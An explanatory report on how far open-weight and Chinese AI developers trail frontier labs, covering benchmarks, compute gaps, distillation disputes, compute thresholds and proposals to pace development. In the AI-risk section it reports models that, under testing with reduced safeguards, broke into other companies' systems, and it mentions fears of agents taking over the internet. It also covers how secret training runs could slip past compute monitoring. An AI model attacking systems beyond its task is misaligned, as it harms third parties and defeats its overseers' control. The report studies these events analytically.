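Followers tend to be further behind on work that takes many steps. One of AISI's simulated attacks is a 32-step break-in to a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse here than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model that was seven months old. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks. It also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill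 or because it lost track of a long plan.

Other evidence points the same way. Mozilla cites a test in which models had to find several facts in a million-token text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41%. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and designing graphics. Mantell and Stewart report that the open models struggled even with the well-defined tasks that closed models did best. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, but SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model was better.

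The same lag in months means a larger gap in ability when the leaders improve faster, as they did after April 2024 and again in 2026. The best ECI score rose by about 13 points a year from August 2025 to April 2026, and by about 19 points a year over the next six months. A follower six months behind would have trailed by about 6.5 points at the slower rate and 9.5 at the faster one.

The measured gap has not clearly grown so far. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven points for 2023 to 2025 and eight for early 2026, while Mozilla put it at five on September 1, 2026. A single good release can move it by several points.

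Mozilla's 4.4-month lag means that the leaders could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. At that ratio, open models can handle tasks of about seven hours when the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks. If the ratio holds until the leaders reach 48 hours, open models will reach about 28, and the difference will have grown from five hours to 20. But the ratio seems to be shrinking, since in Mozilla's data the length of task that open models can handle doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, though Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and a single new leading model could change the trend.

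## How do developers with far less compute keep up?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. The lag formula puts a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute 15 to 25 months behind, depending on how fast methods improve. Yet most estimates for 2026 put the best open-weight models, nearly all Chinese, only four to eight months behind.

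The formula gives a lag of four to eight months for a follower with 30 to 70% of the leader's compute. A follower with the same lag but only 10% of the compute must therefore be getting three to seven times as much out of it as the formula assumes. Growth in the follower's compute explains part of this difference. If its compute doubles every year while it catches up, the unexplained factor shrinks to between 2 and 5.5.

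In April 2026 Epoch AI considered three ways a follower could make up for the rest of the compute gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models. Each helps followers catch up only if it benefits them more than the leaders, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

### Inventing better methods

A shortage of chips gives engineers a reason to use them efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, invented both the compressed attention in V3 and the method of scoring answers against one another that it used to train R1. Small training runs also make it less risky to try an untested idea, because a failure wastes less compute.

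Epoch AI nevertheless expects the leaders to find new methods faster. Checking that a method still works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some of the best methods save more compute the larger the training run. The leaders also pay better. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, DeepSeek pays about half as much. Google and OpenAI, which have always had plenty of compute, were the first to develop the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, though they may not have needed all that compute to do it.

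Anthropic's low compute figures for its 2026 models fit this view, since they suggest that at least one leader is hard to beat on efficiency.

### Copying the leaders' methods

Methods spread when researchers change jobs, talk to friends at other companies or work out from public hints how a rival built something. Knowing that something can be done also helps. Within seven months of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold scored 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and probably took about half as much compute to train. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning training within about two weeks of the o1 announcement.

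Anthropic worries about losing its own methods this way. In autumn 2026 it let METR, the evaluation group, study how fast its research was progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

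But copying can't explain why the lag is so short. Even if followers got every new method immediately, as in the formula, a tenfold gap in compute would still leave them 15 months or more behind. In practice they have to find out how the method works, then spend perhaps three months on a new training run while the leaders keep improving their models. Leaders can copy too, most easily from followers that publish their models.

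Epoch AI cites an economics paper which found that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms in a similar field raise their research spending by 10%. The comparison is rough, but an effect of that size would not make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

### Training on the leaders' output

Distillation, by contrast, clearly favours followers, because they can learn from a rival's stronger model. Leaders use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

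DeepSeek tried it when it released R1. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the same 800,000 examples, mostly model-written solutions, that it had used for R1 itself. The models kept much of R1's ability:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
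| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model came within five points of R1 on the easier mathematics but fell more than 20 points short on the other two tests. The smallest model scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing on the science questions. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than the original kept the same broad range of abilities.

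Distillation needs little data. At around 5,000 tokens each, the examples total about 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what Alibaba had used for pretraining. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on them once takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which costs about $1,200 at the rate in the worked example, not including the cost of creating the examples.

A developer relying on pretraining alone would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to reach the same science scores, and hundreds of times as much or more to reach the same MATH scores. Epoch AI finds it suspicious that the two estimates differ so widely. A follower that only wants to do well on a particular kind of test can save an enormous amount of compute, but this is little evidence about general ability.

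Evidence on broader ability points to smaller savings. The Allen Institute for AI distilled other models as one part of training Olmo 3, which then beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens, and therefore a sixth of the compute. Other improvements contributed, so distillation alone saved less than that. OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some other tests, especially of factual knowledge.

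Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a follower come close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

A several-fold saving from distillation is roughly enough to explain how followers keep up. If distillation makes a follower's compute four times as effective, a tenfold gap shrinks to 2.5-fold. The formula then gives a lag of six months if compute needs fall sixfold a year, or ten months if they fall threefold. Distillation may also be one reason open models trail further on private benchmarks than on public ones, since a distilled model does best at whatever its training examples covered.

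Even with more data, distillation won't let a developer overtake the model it imitates, and it won't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute.

### What did Anthropic accuse its rivals of?

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. On February 23, 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints about Chinese companies that month. In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that people linked to Alibaba had collected even more exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026).

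The last column below converts the alleged exchanges into tokens, at Nathan Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 tokens each.

| Accused | Exchanges alleged | What they were after, according to Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, using software tools, understanding images | 34 billion |
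| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, using software tools | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | – | 288 billion |

These amounts differ too much to support one conclusion about all four companies. MiniMax would have had more than 30 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1, and Lambert thought 100 billion tokens could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek's share is less than half the size of the R1 distillation set. It might have helped with a particular skill, but it can hardly be the main reason DeepSeek stayed close to the frontier.

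Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute because it competes with the accused companies and supports American export controls on chips. It argued that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese developers as proof that the controls don't work.

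None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-owned Global Times either. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the whole industry uses distillation and called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

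The dispute became diplomatic in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Outside researchers saw no evidence of this, and some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

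The Chinese government first responded directly to the accusations on July 27, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The spokesperson said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis, pointed out how soon Chinese models had followed American ones, and said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

The argument about timing has some merit. Kimi K3 came out only about five weeks after Fable 5, which Anthropic had withdrawn from all its customers for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stages of training, which need little data, but is unlikely to have used them to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Earlier Claude models had been available for much longer.

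Evidence from outside Anthropic is thin. Researchers have compared which words and phrases different models overuse, and the patterns suggest that DeepSeek moved from training on OpenAI's output to training on Gemini's. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, though Denain and Wu note that the model could have picked this up from AI-written web pages. Some people also suspect that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's output.

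Stopping the practice would be difficult. Uren describes a large grey market where Chinese students, programmers and companies buy access to American models, often for 70 to 90% less than the official price. Some sellers earn extra by passing on records of their customers' exchanges with the models, which developers can use for distillation. In September, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic made a new accusation that the two companies had sent their own customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own.

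### Is the gap in training runs really tenfold?

That smaller developers keep up may also be less surprising than it seems, because company budgets exaggerate the difference in compute between individual models. A model's capability depends on the compute that goes into it, and the leading developers spend most of their money on other things.

Based on Denain and Wu's estimates, OpenAI's R&D compute budget for 2024 was roughly 35 times MiniMax's and 23 times Z.ai's for the periods they studied. The gap was smaller for final training runs, which cost about $480 million at OpenAI, $32 million at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai. OpenAI spent 18 times as much as Z.ai on these runs and 15 times as much as MiniMax, or about 28 times as much if MiniMax's video models are excluded.

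Anthropic's disclosure gives this explanation better support. Most of its 2026 models probably cost less than $160 million each. Z.ai had spent $27 million on final runs in a year, well before those models came out. A follower that put that whole sum into a single model would then spend at least a sixth of what one of those models cost, although Anthropic's total spending is far more than six times Z.ai's.

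The largest training runs are further apart in size, and Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown somewhat. But the largest runs don't always produce the best models.

The smaller gap in final training runs helps a follower only if it knows how to train as efficiently as Anthropic. It can gain that knowledge through its own research, where the gap in budgets is greatest, or by copying. If Anthropic used a much larger model to improve its smaller ones, as some outsiders suspect, a follower would also need a strong model to learn from. The smaller gap in final runs therefore adds to the effects of copying and distillation but could not replace them.

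### Could the gap widen?

Tang Jie of Z.ai has warned against assuming that China is catching up with the United States in AI. "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening," Tang said, in a remark Epoch AI quoted in April 2026.

Tang's own company, Z.ai, soon supplied some of the evidence against this. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between US and Chinese AI at 6% in June 2026, the lowest on record, after an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year. The gap narrowed partly because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had reached the top of a coding ranking, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3%, according to the state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

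Percentage gaps like these shrink as the best models approach full marks, and other tests from the same summer show a much larger gap. In the British and American hacking test, models tried to turn 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software into working attacks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. The lag in months has shown no clear trend since mid-2024.

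The lag has not lengthened since the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, but the chip shortage does affect Chinese developers. Lv and Zhang reported in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that Z.ai publicly asked for help with its lack of computing power in February 2026.

The controls may matter more from now on, because American developers are about to get data centres with millions of chips each. If distillation is worth a fourfold increase in compute, and the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a compute gap that grew from tenfold to thirtyfold would lengthen the lag from six months to more than 13. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to narrow the gap much in the next two or three years. After that, a lot depends on Chinese chip production, smuggling, how much compute Chinese companies can rent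 abroad, and American policy, which is hard to predict. In June the American government planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

Anthropic argues that export controls also limit distillation, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This is doubtful for simple distillation, since the training in the R1 example took so little compute. A chip shortage would limit pretraining and reinforcement learning more, and developers trying to catch up need both even if they distill.

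Leading developers could keep their best models away from followers. The US government accidentally tested this in June 2026, when the Department of Commerce told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. The government had lifted the order by June 30. Uren thinks such controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only by stopping everyone from using the models, and expects the grey market to get around milder controls.

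A total ban would also cut off the revenue that pays for the next model. Holding a model back for a few months, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, loses less revenue and limits followers to learning from older models in the meantime.

A leading developer can use its best models to speed up its own research before anyone else has them, and it has more chips to run them on. In April, Epoch AI judged this benefit noticeable at most, but thought it could eventually widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

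METR's study of Anthropic provides the best evidence so far. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and looked at internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively attribute about 80% of the current speed-up to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

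Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the estimate falls to 1.4. The difference may be because other developers tune their models more to benchmarks, or because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

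If a follower is six months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and the follower keeps its old pace, it will be nine months behind after a year and 15 months behind after two. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, so the lag should have grown by about three months by late 2026 if only the leaders had sped up. Measurements on public models show no such growth. The followers have probably sped up too, perhaps because they also use AI in their research or have better models to learn from. Some of the growth in the lag may be hidden in models that the leaders have not released.

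## What does the number of developers mean for AI risk and regulation?

People who worry about an AI catastrophe took some comfort in forecasts of rising costs. If only a few companies could afford to build the most powerful models, those companies could agree on precautions, and governments could monitor a few enormous data centres. But by December 2026 at least ten developers were within a year of the leader, and the best open-weight models were only months behind, so most of that comfort has gone. It is less clear that the world is more dangerous as a result, because having very few companies at the frontier is also dangerous.

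### Could governments watch the clusters?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explained how governments could use the industry's concentration to regulate AI. It argued that computing power is much easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled people. Large clusters are hard to hide because they contain thousands of chips and use megawatts of electricity. Governments can count chips and block their sale, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore use compute to find out who is training large models, favour safer projects and enforce rules. The paper also warned that careless controls could invade people's privacy and concentrate power.

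Their argument gets weaker as dangerous models need less compute. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs 3,000 chips instead of the 30,000 in the worked example, which makes it much easier to hide. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. This worried backslashN, a LessWrong user, who thought it undermined most proposals for international agreements based on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make developers publish their algorithmic advances. It assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another LessWrong user replied that secret projects now looked easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

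Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that compute has become about three times as effective since Anthropic pretrained Claude Fable 5, so matching that model would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. If that requirement falls sixfold a year, 10²⁵ FLOP will be enough 15 months later. A secret project would also need chips for experiments, unless it could copy methods that others had already tested.

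### Does every new developer add risk?

Suppose that AI reaches a level at which one serious mistake, such as losing control of a model, could kill everyone. Every developer that reaches this level might make the mistake. If each of n developers makes it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is about 6% with three developers and about 18% with ten. The 2% is an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure. When the probabilities are this small, halving the number of developers lowers the overall chance about as much as halving each developer's risk. Five developers at 2% and ten at 1% both give a chance of just under 10%.

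Different developers probably make correlated mistakes, because they use similar network designs and training methods, hire one another's staff and sometimes train on one another's output. Their models may therefore all have the same flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI had been testing the models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. Meta reported in August that its AI had also hacked another company. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

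Amodei blamed the OpenAI incident on misaligned models, which attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group of AI agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Woodward and Rogoyski blamed the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Whichever explanation is right, several companies made similar mistakes within a short time.

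Shared flaws make the total risk lower than the formula implies, because several failures then happen together instead of adding separate chances of disaster. The total also depends on whether the developers who arrive later are safer or less safe than the first. The table shows how much these assumptions matter:

| Assumption | Three developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% each, independent | 6% | 18% |
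| 2% each, half of it from a flaw they all share | 4% | 10% |
| 2% each, all of it from a flaw they all share | 2% | 2% |
| Better defences cut the risk from the last seven to 1% each | 6% | 12% |
| The last seven are less careful, at 5% each | 6% | 34% |

Defences could improve before other developers catch up, as Anthropic intended when it held back Claude Mythos Preview. A lag of four to eight months leaves time to fix many weaknesses. But Woodward and Rogoyski think that AI may already be finding weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them. They also report that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. A weakly defended company could therefore already be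 vulnerable to a model that anyone can download.

The risk of deliberate misuse depends less on the number of developers than on whether any of them publishes its model's weights. A company can cut off a customer who uses its closed model for crime, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### The dangers of having only a few

Concentration could do harm even without an AI catastrophe. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) argues that a company with enough market power becomes a kind of private government. It decides who can use an important service and on what terms, and the people affected may have no way to appeal. Marciniak considers the risk greatest when people need the service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to challenge them.

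Concentration also makes safety claims harder to check. Marciniak notes that researchers without large amounts of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge what companies say about their frontier models. Researchers who depend on those same companies for compute are also not fully independent.

Governments can misuse a concentrated market too. When the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that any country without a frontier developer now depends on permission that another government can withdraw within days. They recommend open-weight models as a partial safeguard, although these models are the hardest to control if they turn out to be dangerous.

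David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a commercial case for open models. He said calling Chinese open models stolen would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He pointed out that two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and Cursor, had built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

More developers would not solve all these problems. Marciniak points out that many models that appear to compete can depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier. Having few developers does not guarantee cooperation either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of companies racing for customers and investment as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes", and objects to letting them regulate themselves. Three companies can reach an agreement more easily than ten, but each has more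 to gain from breaking it if the winner takes most of the market.

### Which models do compute thresholds cover?

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the large ones must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. At the rate in the worked example, a training run at the European threshold costs about $16 million and one at the Californian threshold about $160 million.

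A compute threshold has practical advantages. Epoch AI notes that developers decide before training roughly how much compute they will use, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that amounts can be compared across companies. A regulator can use the threshold to choose which models to examine without assuming that compute measures how dangerous they are.

Any fixed threshold will cover more models as budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each line by the end of 2028:

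| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would use 30 to 40% of it to train models they released. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

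Kumar and Manning's forecast of how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP now looks too high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that threshold, even though the company's compute budget grew about fourfold a year. But the forecast could instead be too low, because the database they used leaves out many less prominent models. The forecast also counts models rather than developers, and some of those models will fall outside the laws. For example, the European Union would not regulate a model available only in China.

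A bigger problem for regulators is that capable models can fall below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek's R1 was below both, while Meta's less capable Llama 3.1-405B was well above the European one. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes such cases more likely because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The European Union counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not. None of the thresholds account for tools added after training, such as web access or a programming environment.

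In 2026 Anthropic proposed lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would temporarily bring many leading models back under the rules. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about 15 months of progress, or 25 months if it falls threefold. According to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, the lower threshold would also cover about twice as many models as the current one by the end of 2028. Many of them would be far from the frontier by then.

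Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, it would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But regulators would need to know the size of that run, which leading developers usually keep secret. A model as dangerous as last year's best could also fall below the threshold because the largest run had grown. Such a threshold therefore works better for risks that appear first at the frontier than for risks that begin at a fixed level of capability.

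Epoch AI suggests combining compute with tests of what models can do, or regulating whole companies instead of individual models. Regulating companies would avoid arguments over which compute belongs to which model, but a small company that distils a dangerous model might still escape a rule based on company size.

### Can the leaders slow down while others catch up?

In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace of development. He argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks, but that "an extra year or two" would now be valuable. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Amodei noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult and need government support, so even a small group of companies cannot simply arrange a slowdown among themselves.

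In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with access similar to that of employees. It would also put a "speed limit" on AI systems that help build their successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), the government could also block a training run if the model was becoming too capable for its safeguards. Amodei now prefers limits based on capability to limits on research compute, because capability limits reward companies for improving safety.

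Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

Some critics consider these delays far too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calculates that 14-day waits over six generations of models would gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in an existing model of how fast AI might improve itself. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day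 wait by 37, because researchers could keep using the previous AI, which was only slightly worse.

Developers outside the agreement would limit the effect of even a much stricter slowdown. Suppose these followers are six months behind the leaders and keep their present pace. They would catch up in six months if the leaders stopped completely, or in a year if the leaders continued at half speed. Either way, the leaders would have delayed the frontier by six months, and the followers would set the pace from then on. The leaders can therefore delay the frontier by at most the length of their lead. Most estimates put that lead at four to eight months for public models, perhaps a few months more if unreleased models count, which is less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

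This calculation probably understates how much time the leaders could gain, because the followers' pace depends partly on the leaders. If the leaders stopped releasing better models, followers would have no new ones to distil and would have to make further progress with much less compute. They might then slow down well before they caught up, or soon afterwards. No one knows by how much, because the leaders have never stopped for long enough.

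Amodei's waiting period restricts how a company uses a new model in its own research, but does not by itself stop the company from selling access to the model. A foreign developer could then distil the model during the waiting period. A delay before public release would prevent this.

Any agreement also needs a way to check that companies are keeping to it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company record how it uses all its chips and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses more of its chips to serve customers. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%. A company could still cheat by hiding compute it had rented elsewhere or by describing capabilities research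 as safety work.

OpenAI has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies would promise not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. A limit that blocked GPT-4.5 could have allowed o3, which is more capable.

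American politics may determine whether any of these limits become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders support AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, published on the same day as Amodei's, gives the government no role in enforcing them.

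An American law would still not cover the Chinese companies that make most of the best open-weight models. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. If those controls tripled the compute gap and so doubled the lag, the leaders could slow down for about twice as long before the followers caught up.
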